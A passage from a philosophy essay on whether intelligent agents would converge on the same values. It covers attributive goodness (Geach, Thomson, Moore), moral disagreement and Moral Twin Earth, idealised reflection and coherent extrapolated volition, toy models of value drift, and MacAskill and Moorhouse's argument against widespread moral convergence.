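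If "best" always means morally best, the first premise is that intelligent agents are better at working out what is morally best, which many realists believe. But to conclude that they will also choose it, we need a further premise, that an agent who works out what is morally best will want to do it more than anything else. Even internalism implies only that the agent will have some motivation to do it. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't bring any such aim with it, so the missing premise assumes most of what the argument was meant to prove.

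### Good what?

The equivocation is easy to miss because "best" looks complete without a standard, though the British philosopher Peter Geach thought it never is. In *Good and Evil* (1956), he compares a red car with a good car. Suppose I can see that a distant object is red but can't make out what it is, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Between us we know that it is a red car. We couldn't learn that it was a good car by one of us seeing that it was good and the other that it was a car. "Good" is more like "big", since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach calls such adjectives *attributive*, because what they convey depends on the noun.

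If Geach is right, asking whether something is good makes no sense without a noun for "good" to modify, and some nouns are too empty to help. His example is the murder of Julius Caesar. It was a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, a bad thing to happen to a living organism, and a good or bad act by his killers. But Geach thinks it would be senseless to ask whether it was a good *event*. "Option" seems about as empty as "event", so on his view "the best option" needs to be made more specific too.

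This doesn't make goodness a matter of opinion. Someone who doesn't care about cricket can still know what a good wicket for batting is. Geach compares "good" with "the square of". Each number has exactly one square, even though we can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number. In the same way, knives and stomachs can have different standards of goodness that don't depend on anyone's tastes.

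It does mean that knowing what is good need not affect what an agent chooses. Geach points out that calling something a good knife influences only people who want a knife. An officer recruiting for a secret raid may want a good burglar, but most of us don't.

Geach noticed that this leaves a gap between knowing which acts are bad and avoiding them. He tried to close it by arguing that people can do without knives but can't avoid choosing how to act, so calling a human act good or bad should matter to everybody, whatever else they want. This would supply the premise that the argument about intelligence needs. But having to choose something doesn't commit a person to any particular standard for choosing it. Everyone who gets dressed has to choose clothes, and a man may still want only to keep warm and not care about dressing well. The burglar also has to choose how to act, and he chooses by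 what profits him. Geach would need to show that "human act" brings its own standard, as "knife" does, and that the burglar already cares about meeting it. He admitted that the first step was harder for acts than for knives, and he didn't say what the standard was.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, extended Geach's point beyond nouns. In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) holds that all goodness is goodness in some way. A thing can be good for making cheesecake, a person can be good at chess, and rain can be good for the tree in the garden. When one fan calls a football result good and another calls it bad, it would be odd to ask which was right, because the result was good for one team and bad for the other. Thomson also argues that it makes no sense to ask whether St Francis was better than chocolate, because he was morally good and chocolate tastes good. If goodness were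 a single property that both had, we could ask which had more of it.

Thomson argues against consequentialism, which she defines as the view that a person ought to do whatever will make the world best. The phrase "the best world" doesn't specify what the world should be best for, or best at. She admits that the view still sounds almost impossible to deny. The world will go one way or another whatever someone does, so it seems that all we can do is compare the ways it might go and pick the best.

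We could define the best outcome as the one that is best for people overall, adding up everyone's gains and losses. The view is then clear, but it no longer sounds undeniable. Suppose I could gain a lot by causing you a small loss, and nobody else would be affected. The outcome would be better for people overall, but Thomson denies that my gaining more than you lose counts in favour of my doing it. Similarly, the claim that an intelligent agent will choose the best option sounds obvious only while "best" is undefined.

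### Could something be simply good?

Many moral realists think that some things are good without being good for anyone or good of their kind. G. E. Moore gave the classic defence of this view in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argues that good is a simple quality, like yellow. We can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but yellow has no parts, so we can't explain it to someone who has never seen it. Physicists can say which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but the vibrations aren't what we see. Similarly, it may be true that everything good is pleasant, but "good" can't mean "pleasant". If it did, saying that pleasure is good would only be saying that pleasure is pleasure.

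According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore thought we know such truths by direct insight, without inferring them from anything else.

In *Simply Good*, Tucker defends Moore against Geach and Thomson. He agrees with Thomson that no property is common to everything that is good in some way. Everything is good in some way, since even an object with no other merits would be a good example of one. But Tucker argues that Moore meant a narrower property, *intrinsic goodness*, which a thing has because of its own nature and would keep if nothing else existed.

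Tucker also replies to the argument from grammar, using the word "famous". Someone can be a famous philosopher without being famous, since many famous philosophers are unknown outside philosophy, and in this respect "famous" works like "good". But Barack Obama is simply famous, so an adjective that usually depends on its noun can sometimes stand alone. Pigden, in *Identifying Goodness*, also argues that "good" has both uses.

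Thomson accepts the point about "famous" but says that we understand it only because we know what being simply famous is, namely being well known, and that nobody has told us what being simply good is. Tucker answers that every theory has to leave some idea undefined, and that the idea of being simply good is already familiar. People think, for example, that the suffering an earthquake causes is bad in itself. Thomson could reply that the suffering is bad for the victims and that "bad in itself" describes nothing further. Grammar can't settle this. It gives someone who finds the idea of intrinsic goodness clear no good reason to abandon it, but Moore has no definition to offer someone who finds it unclear.

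If Moore is right, "the best option" makes sense without any further standard, because it is the option whose results contain the most intrinsic goodness. Moore thought that an act is right only if no alternative would have had intrinsically better results, so he could accept the second premise of the argument about intelligence. But he would still have to explain why an intelligent agent would pursue intrinsic goodness. If good is like yellow, an agent might always recognise it but care little about it.

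### Better without a best

Even when speakers agree on what matters, there may be no best option. Suppose a government has three plans for dealing with an epidemic, and its advisers score each plan's likely results out of ten for people's welfare and for their liberty.

| Plan | Welfare | Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 7 |

Plan B is better than plan C on both counts, so nobody who cares about welfare and liberty has a reason to prefer C to B. But A is better than B for welfare and worse for liberty. To rank them, we have to decide how much each consideration matters. Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to welfare, so that liberty gets the rest. The totals are

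A: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

Plan A wins if 3 + 6w is greater than 8 − 3w, which is true when *w* is more than 5/9. Two ministers who accept every score in the table can therefore choose different plans. One who gives welfare 60 per cent of the weight will choose A, by 6.6 to 6.2, while one who gives it 50 per cent will choose B, by 6.5 to 6.

The result of giving welfare and liberty equal weight depends on the units, so equal weights are not neutral. If the advisers had scored welfare out of 20 and left liberty as it was, A would have 18 for welfare and 3 for liberty, and B would have 10 and 8. Equal weights would then favour A, although nothing about the epidemic or the plans had changed.

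There may be one correct weight that better-informed ministers would discover, or a range of weights, none more correct than the others. If the whole range lies above 5/9, A is still the best plan. If the range includes weights on both sides of 5/9, neither A nor B is better than the other. They aren't equally good either, since a slight improvement to A wouldn't make it better than B. The ranking is then *incomplete*. As with Parfit's imprecise comparisons, fully informed ministers could agree that the ranking is incomplete and still want different plans.

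Knowing that some ways of reasoning about morality are worse than others doesn't show that one of them is best, just as knowing that plan C is worse than plan B didn't tell us which plan was best. People sometimes overlook this and conclude that there must be a best way, which all good reasoners would eventually adopt. But we can rule out reasoning that lets preferences run in a circle and still be left with Ines, who wants the bridge, Karl, who wants to save the frogs, and even Caligula. There may be a best way to reason about morality, but it takes a separate argument to show this.

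### Do people with different standards disagree?

If Ines calls the bridge the best plan by her standard and Karl denies that it is best by his, they may not be contradicting each other. Hare thought this created a problem for anyone who takes "good" to describe things. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and learns from his phrasebook which of their words means "good". Both he and the cannibals use the word to praise people, but he praises those who are meek and gentle, while they praise those who are bold and collect a lot of scalps.

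In Hare's example, a missionary calls gentle people "good" and islanders call fierce people "good". If the word only described the qualities each speaker applies it to, the missionary would be saying that gentle people are gentle, and the islanders would be saying that fierce people are fierce. They would have nothing to argue about, yet they clearly disagree. Hare concluded that both use "good" to commend, and that their disagreement is more like a clash of commands than a conflict of beliefs. Merli (2020), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, points out that this argument depends on the assumption that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words.

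Boyd, one of the realists who traced moral disputes to errors of fact, held instead that a word refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it over time, even if they have many false beliefs about that property. People used "water" for H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry. The missionary and the islanders might likewise be responding to the same property, which at least one side understands very badly.

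Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, object that theories like Boyd's still fail to count some real disagreements as disagreements. Their best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement, is Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where people use the word "right" when they deliberate and are generally motivated to do what they call right. In the example, the property that regulates the use of "right" is maximising happiness on Earth but obeying certain duties on Moral Twin Earth.

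If an Earthling says it is right to break a promise to one person to make several others happier, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it isn't, then on Boyd's theory their words refer to different properties, so both statements could be true. Horgan and Timmons accept that some apparent disagreements are like this. If one person says that the national president is a crook and another says that he isn't, they could be talking about different countries. But the Earthling and the visitor do seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons call a theory *chauvinistic* if it ties the meaning of a word so closely to one group's use of it that real disagreements with other groups disappear.

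Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, tries to preserve the disagreement between the Earthling and the visitor while still holding that "right" refers to something. He thinks moral words refer to kinds, as "water" does, but to moral kinds, whose boundaries are set by moral theory. Two acts could have little in common scientifically and still belong to the same moral kind. The Earthling and the visitor can therefore be talking about the same thing even though different natural properties regulate their use of moral words. But on this view, we can't be sure that they are until we know which moral theory is correct.

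Moral Twin Earth also bears on what convergence would amount to. If Boyd's theory is right, the people of each planet could come to believe every truth about what they call "right", and neither group would be mistaken, but the two groups would still want to treat promises differently. If Sayre-McCord is right instead, and the people of one planet are mistaken, it doesn't follow that learning more would correct their mistake.

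Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane tried to explain how faultless disagreement is possible. Their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that whether a moral claim is true depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. On this view, when Priya says that eating meat is wrong and Colin denies it, they are talking about the same claim, which is true by Priya's standards and false by Colin's. They contradict each other, because no single set of standards makes both of them right, but neither has made a mistake by his or her own standards.

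Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, thinks that radical disagreement is possible even if moral truth is not relative to anything, a combination he calls *divergentism*. When two people disagree in this way, at least one of them has a false belief, but not because she overlooked evidence or reasoned badly. Davis has in mind theories on which moral truth depends partly on human responses or practices, which may not be definite enough to lead everyone who reasons well to the same answer.

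Davis also points out that relativists need to explain disagreement between people who share a standard. The two ministers both hold that welfare and liberty matter, but they disagree about which plan is best because their standard doesn't determine how much each one counts. A relativist could say that each minister has a second standard for interpreting the first, but the second might be just as indefinite. Davis argues that relativists must therefore accept that some people disagree within a single standard without any failure of reasoning.

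David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that some disputes that seem to be about facts are really *metalinguistic negotiations*, or disputes about what a word should mean. Suppose two managers are choosing the best employee of the year. One favours Femi, who sold the most, and the other favours Greta, who helped everybody else. They agree about the sales figures and about how much Greta helped, but disagree about what should count as "best", and they care because there is a prize. A realist could say the same of the Earthling and the visitor, which would explain why they seem to disagree even though their words refer to different properties.

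This would not have satisfied Moore, who complained that some philosophers tell us how people use the word "good" when we asked them what is good. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that they are talking about how people *should* use it, which a dictionary can't settle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to realists who borrow this idea. If the Earthling and the visitor mean different things by "right", they may also mean different things by "should", so they could be talking past each other about how to use the word as well.

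Clearing up the meanings of words wouldn't change what the parties want. If the missionary and the islanders discovered that they had been using "good" for different qualities, they could stop using the word, and the missionary would still want the islanders to put down their spears. Stevenson would call this a disagreement in attitude.

### Wanting what is best and wanting to do whatever is best

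The argument about intelligence needed the premise that intelligent agents want to do what is best. This premise can mean two things, even when we know which standard "best" refers to. Suppose Sam and Tara both believe that the Italian restaurant on Mill Street is the best in town. Sam wants to eat at that restaurant, while Tara wants to eat at whichever restaurant is best, so they both plan to go to Mill Street. If a reliable friend tells them that the French restaurant on Bridge Street is better, Tara will change her plans, but Sam may believe the friend and still want to go to the Italian one.

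Forethought makes the same distinction about morality, using the example of a woman called Alice who wants to help the poor and believes that this is best. If that is all she wants, she wants what is best *de re* (Latin for "of the thing"), and she wouldn't change her behaviour if she learned that something else was best. But she may also want to do whatever is best, and want to help the poor partly because she thinks that is best. She then wants what is best *de dicto* ("of what is said"). If she learned that she was wrong, she would have a reason to change, and she might even look for mistakes in her own values.

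This matters most for final values. New facts can change what Alice does even if her desire is only de re. If she learns that her charity wastes its money, she will give to another, because she still wants to help the poor. But suppose she comes to believe that preventing animal suffering is more important. Her desire to help the poor doesn't depend on its being the most important thing, so the new belief doesn't change that desire. If she also wanted to do whatever is best, the belief would give her a motive to help animals.

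Externalists often use a desire of this kind to explain why people's motives follow their moral judgments, as when Jones stopped picketing the abortion clinic. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith objected that this explanation attributes the wrong motive to good people. He thought that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children, and that someone who cares about these things only because they are right has made a fetish of morality. If a father read to his daughter every night only because it was the right thing to do, she would probably be hurt to find out. On Smith's account, when a good person changes her moral judgment, the new judgment itself leads her to care directly about something new.

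Externalists have replied that Smith's objection applies only to people whose sole motive is to do what is right. A father can love reading to his daughter and also want to do what is right. The second desire may make no difference on most evenings, but it might stop him from favouring her over her brother.

People also seem to need this desire when they are unsure what to do. Suppose a woman's father has dementia and is no longer safe at home, but begs her not to move him into care. She loves him and wants to respect his wishes, but these motives conflict, and she wonders what would be right. Smith could say that she is really wondering what would be kindest or most respectful, but she may know that already. She wants to know which matters more, and few people would call that a fetish.

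The desire to do whatever is best can also coexist with direct concern. It could lead Alice to read about farm animals and visit a few farms until she cared about the animals for their own sake.

These replies are strongest if the desire to do whatever is best is one motive among several. But such a modest desire may not change an agent's aims very much. Forethought asks you to imagine buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after many years of honest reflection you could no longer justify spending the money on your partner rather than on somebody else. Most people would buy the present anyway. And if externalism is true, a highly intelligent agent could have no desire at all to do whatever is best.

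Agents who have this desire may still want different things. The missionary and an islander could both sincerely want to do whatever is good. If they use "good" to refer to different properties, they have different desires, and learning more about what is good would only make each of them better at pursuing his own aims. If they use it to refer to the same property, at least one of them would change his aims, but only after learning that he was wrong.

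## Would different ways of reflecting lead to the same values?

Suppose the missionary wants to find out whether he is wrong about what is good. He could read all of moral philosophy, live among the islanders for ten years, or sit alone and look for inconsistencies in his beliefs. Philosophers often appeal to what a person would want if he knew more and thought for longer, but this has no definite meaning until they say how he learns and thinks. If these methods would leave him with different values, there is no single set of values he would reach by reflecting, and so no definite set for anyone else to converge on with him.

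Sometimes the method of reflection hardly matters. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines being thirsty but no longer wanting to drink from a glass after learning that it contains poison. Almost any way of learning this would have the same effect, because the drinker's final values, the things they want for their own sake, don't change. The method matters more when reflection is supposed to change those values.

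### Order, vividness and simplicity

Nina has no settled view about sacrificing one person to save several. On Monday she hears about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. She thinks diverting it is right, and concludes that people should always save the greater number. On Tuesday she hears about a doctor who could save five patients by killing one for his organs. She is horrified, but she trusts her new principle and dismisses her horror as prejudice.

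If she had heard about the doctor first, she might have concluded that nobody may kill one person to save others, and then dismissed her approval of diverting the tram. Either way, she would have considered the same two cases and made no factual mistake. She could reconsider both cases, but the principle she had already adopted would affect how she saw them.

The values a person reaches by reflecting also depend on how vividly she learns the facts. Reading in a table that a famine killed 200,000 people may affect her less than watching a film about one family that starved. According to Miyazono, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu holds that a desire has stronger effects the more vividly we represent the things we associate with it. Making every fact as vivid as possible wouldn't be neutral, because some facts, such as a child drowning, are easier to picture than others, such as a slightly higher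 risk of cancer for a million strangers.

People also have to decide how strongly to favor simple principles. Suppose Nina scores each principle by counting how many of her ten firmest intuitions it fits and subtracting a penalty for each clause. A principle with one clause fits seven intuitions, and a principle with four clauses fits nine. If the penalty is half a point, the complicated principle wins 7 to 6.5. If it is a whole point, the simple one wins 6 to 5. A scientist might defend the penalty on the grounds that simple theories have more often turned out to be true. An anti-realist can't say this about moral principles, and needs some other reason to prefer one penalty to another.

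### The main proposals

Philosophers have tried to describe the right procedure in several ways. The American philosopher Roderick Firth suggested in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The procedure gives one answer only if all such observers would react alike, and they might not, because normal human beings have different temperaments.

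Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian, replaced the observer with the person herself. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures every relevant fact that scientists of her day accept, and whatever she still wants afterwards is rational for her to want. What is good for her therefore depends partly on the scientific knowledge of her time.

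Peter Railton, another American philosopher, asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why this might help. An uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, but needn't want the labourer to spend his evenings on them. But Shemmer objects that the informed self needs some standard for turning his own desires into advice. If we tell him to want whatever is good for the labourer, we are using the idea Railton was trying to explain.

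Brandt's and Railton's accounts are about what is good for a particular person, and they don't imply that two people would want the same things if both were fully informed. Norlin (1995) thinks this is easy to miss because we tend to picture full information as a high place from which everyone sees the same view.

Nina was using a rough version of a fourth method, which John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. A person adjusts her principles to fit her judgments about cases, and her judgments to fit her principles, until nothing needs changing. Some realists say that present moral disagreement doesn't threaten their view because most people have never done this. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, argues that this defence works only if the method would lead people to agree, and that it probably wouldn't.

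In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The machine would follow these wishes only where they agreed, so the proposal needs some convergence but doesn't guarantee any.

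Learning can also give people new things to disagree about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether every cell in a mathematical game will eventually switch off. The hunter-gatherer could not want what the scientist wants without first learning what a computer is.

*CEV*, a blog post about Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. It favors combining everyone's wishes first and then extrapolating the result. The order can make a large difference. Suppose reflection makes people's views more extreme, so that anyone who gives an animal's pain more than half the weight of a human's comes to give it full weight, and anyone who gives it less than half comes to give it none. Lena starts at 0.4 and Omar at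 0.8. If they reflect first, Lena ends at 0 and Omar at 1, and they have no shared view to act on. If we average their views first, we get 0.6, which reflection turns into 1.

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, another blog post, treats convergence as a question for psychology. The question is whether some series of arguments would lead everyone to the same moral views, and whether there is only one such series. Suppose one course of lectures would turn everybody into a utilitarian, another would turn everybody into a Kantian, and people would be happy with either result. Whoever chose the lectures could then decide which view everyone came to share.

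### Can one mind take in every life?

Proposals that require full information assume that a single mind could have it. Rosati (1995) doubts this in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She considers someone choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each choice would make the chooser a different person with different values.

Norlin explains the difficulty by contrasting such choices with choosing an ice cream flavour. You can taste liquorice and then peach without becoming someone else. But a life of close attention to other people's feelings requires sensitivities that a life of cheerful obliviousness would destroy. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change her character so completely for each that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

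Sobel raised a similar problem in 1994, arguing that some experiences reveal things nobody could learn from a description, so a fully informed adviser would have to live each of the lives she was comparing. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of his paper by the blogger Gwern, describes two ways she might do this. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But falling in love for the first time would be very different for someone who remembered three hundred earlier first loves. Or she might forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. She might remember loving the monastery as a monk and despising it as a soldier, and still have to decide which judgment to trust.

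Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that full information would remove limitations that fundamentally shape our capacity to value things.

These arguments don't prove that such an adviser is impossible. Norlin points out that Rosati mainly shows how puzzling it is to imagine one, and perhaps a mind very unlike ours could understand a life without living it. Gwern replies that Sobel expects the adviser never to make a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other moral theory. Rosati's problem also might not arise if "fully informed" meant only knowing everything the person herself was capable of knowing. But people are capable of knowing different things, so agents fully informed in this sense might not share even their factual beliefs.

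Even if the adviser is possible, full information may not settle what even one person would want. In Shemmer's example, a man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the information permits but doesn't require. Another version of him could presumably know all the same things and not convert. We could say that neither life is better for him than the other, as with the two plans for the epidemic, but then his informed selves have no single answer to agree on.

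A person may also not care what her adviser wants. In Norlin's example, someone who hates chocolate sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. Rosati makes a related complaint, that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives and so ignore her ideals about whom to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are among her motives. But people have different ideals, so counting them as motives gives people another way to end up with different values.

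Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that values depend on our desires should want to improve those desires. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the batteries wouldn't matter. A subjectivist can answer that the thirsty man wanted water, not poison, and that information helps people want things as they really are. That seems a good reason to correct his mistake about the glass, but it isn't obviously a reason for Nina to prefer simple principles, or to hear about the tram before the doctor.

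### Two simple models

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the Forethought essay, think that humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so people whose values are similar now could still diverge as they reflect more. They compare this to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres each, in any direction, the two are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. In a note, they model reflection as a random walk.

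Here is a version with numbers. Treat each person's values as a point on a map, and suppose two people start one unit apart. Each takes 100 steps of one unit in random directions, independently of the other. Steps that bring them together and steps that take them apart cancel out on average, but every step still adds 1 to the expected square of the distance between them:

expected squared distance = 1 + 100 + 100 = 201

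The square root of 201 is about 14, so they typically end up about 14 units apart.

Now suppose that there is an endpoint that attracts them both, and each step removes a tenth of a person's remaining distance from it. The gap between them also shrinks by a tenth each time, so after 50 steps it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 units. If they have different endpoints, the gap between the endpoints remains however long they reflect. The table adds a case in which the endpoints are 10 units apart, and another in which people are drawn to a shared endpoint but also take a random unit step each time. (Where steps are random, the figure is the square root of the expected squared distance.)

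| How people reflect | Gap after 10 steps | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps only | 4.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Shared endpoint | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| Endpoints 10 units apart | 6.9 | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| Shared endpoint and random steps | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the random walk, nothing draws people towards any particular view, and they never influence each other or meet the same arguments. Real people read many of the same books, which could make their steps correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, they would still move apart, but more slowly. After 100 steps, the expected squared distance between them would be only 21, so they would typically be about 4.6 units apart.

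The model with a shared endpoint assumes most of what a defender of convergence needs to prove. A realist could say that the endpoint is the moral truth, and someone who believes in a common human nature could say that this nature determines it, but both would have to show that people would reach it from wherever they start. Seeing people's values move closer together wouldn't be enough to show this. If two people's values started 30 units apart and had endpoints 10 units apart, the gap would shrink at every step but never fall below 10.

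### MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse use *WAM-convergence* to mean widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power reach the correct moral view and act on it. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of his and Moorhouse's essay, MacAskill writes that a surprising number of people expect something like this, including some with anti-realist views. These people think that even a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of producing a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

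If realism is true, what is right doesn't depend on what people want, so it may be far from anything they want now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view to seem weird, even alien, to most people. If externalism is also true, people could accept this view without changing how they act. If internalism is true, accepting it would motivate them to act on it, but they might avoid finding out about it, much as people avoid lectures about how much to give to charity. Even advisers who had worked everything out might fail to persuade them, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

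When the essay considers what follows if realism is false, it concentrates on subjectivism. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, so accurate convergence would mean that everyone came to share your present preferences. By the same reasoning, for someone else it would mean that everyone came to share theirs, and nobody expects both. A more sophisticated subjectivist says the better outcome is the one an idealised version of you would prefer. People would then agree if there were one correct way to idealise them. But someone who doubts that there are objectively correct values has little reason to believe in an objectively correct way to idealise people, and can ask why she should follow it if she prefers another.

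MacAskill and Moorhouse think there are too many *free parameters* (questions that facts and logic leave open) for people to reach the same values if everyone chooses their own procedure. Even two hedonistic utilitarians would have to agree about which experiences are best. The essay quotes Parfit's remark that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common. People who aren't hedonists also have to decide what else is valuable, how to trade it off against happiness, and how quickly more of it stops mattering. The procedures have free parameters too, such as Nina's penalty for complexity and how far people are willing to move from their starting views.

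Even if two people would probably agree on any one of these questions, they may not agree on all of them. If there were 50 such questions and they had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, their chance of agreeing on all of them would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. The real chance would be higher because answers probably come in clusters. Someone who cares only about happiness, for example, has answered several questions at once.

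One reply is that anti-realists could converge on whatever experiences attract people most strongly, since these at least have something in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as hard exercise and sad films.

The realist half of the argument seems weaker to me than the anti-realist half only if one thinks of reflection as a single leap.

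Someone who reflects gradually can see where her thoughts are leading and stop before she reaches the truth, which she couldn't do if she leapt straight to it. But gradual reflection also gives her time to get used to unfamiliar ideas, and each step may seem reasonable to her, so a view that seemed alien at first could come to seem obvious. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow in a note that, on strong forms of realism, people might come to want what is good as they reflect.

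Some positions also fit neither half of the argument. If Smith's recent account of agency is right, for example, agents who met his ideal would share two final values no matter how they reflected.

How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on another premise, which the essay calls "no easy eutopia". The premise is that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value the future could have. Suppose two people are one unit apart on the map of values. If a future loses half its value for every 10 units it lies from someone's ideal, each will think the other's ideal future is 93 per cent as good as their own. If it loses half its value for every tenth of a unit, each will think the other's ideal is about a thousandth as good. Someone who thinks that many different futures would be nearly as good as possible can accept all the free parameters and worry much less about them.

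### Trading instead of agreeing

People with different values may still be able to get most of what they want by trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have his money. Annie and Bob's bargain over recycling and litter was a similar trade, made for moral reasons.

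Trade works best when people care about different things or can share the same resources. Suppose hedonists and admirers of wisdom each control half of a planet. If they build separate societies, each group gets half of what it would get from controlling the whole planet. Each might get 90 per cent if they instead build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Similar values can make trade harder. Two groups may both care about worship above all but worship different gods, so they can't build a temple that satisfies both. Each might find it easier to bargain with environmentalists. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect trade to become harder as people grow very rich. Once people have satisfied the desires that are easy to satisfy, they may be left wanting as many resources as possible, and two groups that want every galaxy for different purposes have little to offer each other.

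Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless Priya pays him. If people used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats, and good and bad things counted equally, the future would lose about 2 per cent of its possible value. If bad things counted a hundred times as much, the total would be 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01, and the future would be slightly worse than nothing.

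Trade also can't help a moral view that nobody with any power holds. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore still requires some people to reach the correct view and act on it, though perhaps as few as one in a million. MacAskill thinks partial convergence, combined with trade, is the most likely route to a near-best future. His best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

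### Do small differences between humans matter?

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. A very powerful machine that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. He thinks such a future would be almost worthless.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, points out that this argument also applies to humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss. If a machine with their values would ruin the future, so would they, given the same power. Similarly, classical utilitarians can support many of the same charities today as negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

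The usual reply is that human minds share a common design. People have nearly the same genes, similar brains and emotions, and childhoods in which somebody looked after them, while an artificial mind might have none of these. Yudkowsky suggests that even a psychopath may share a moral outlook with the rest of us if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about other people.

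Carlsmith grants that humans are more like one another than like machines. But he thinks the reply works only if they are similar enough to end up with nearly the same values, and that nobody has shown they are. In the toy models, a common design could explain why people start close together and take correlated steps. It would lead them to the same endpoint only if it also settled how they answered the questions that facts and logic leave open. Priya and Colin have the same kind of brain, but that hasn't settled whether they should eat cattle. People may also be able to alter their own minds one day, and would then share less of that design.

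Another reply is that most people care to some extent about others getting what they want. If Colin had unlimited power, he might leave Priya a large part of the universe to run as she liked, even if he thought her ideas were silly, whereas a machine might not. MacAskill and Moorhouse heard a similar reply from readers who expected to keep this concern for others after reflecting. They compare that expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends for ever, since people who have reflected for long enough may have little in common with their present selves. That is a reason for doubt, but concern for other people is less specific than a theory of which experiences are best, so it may survive more changes.

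Carlsmith also notices that the fragility argument is hard to limit to machines. A woman who reads a novel tomorrow may end up with slightly different values. If every small difference were disastrous, she would have to fear her own future self as well as her neighbours and the machine. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent with enough power to remake the universe according to its own values. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because none of them has that much power.

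## Do people agree more about morality when they know more and reason better?

No one has full information or reasons without error, but some people know more or reason better than others. If ignorance and bad reasoning cause most moral disagreement, those people should agree with one another more than other people do. Researchers have also looked for people who agree about the facts and still disagree about what is right, which would be evidence against that explanation.

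### Hopi children and their birds

Richard Brandt, who wanted people to test their desires by vividly picturing the facts, made one of the first such searches. Anthropologists had described many moral codes very different from his own, but they rarely made clear how much of the difference came from nonmoral beliefs, such as beliefs about gods. So Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest himself and published his results in 1954.

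The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes Brandt's best-known example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few of the birds lived long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Many white Americans would have objected, so Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. His informants didn't believe that animals were incapable of pain or that a bird that suffered would be rewarded after death. He concluded that groups sometimes judge the same thing differently even when they have the same beliefs about it.

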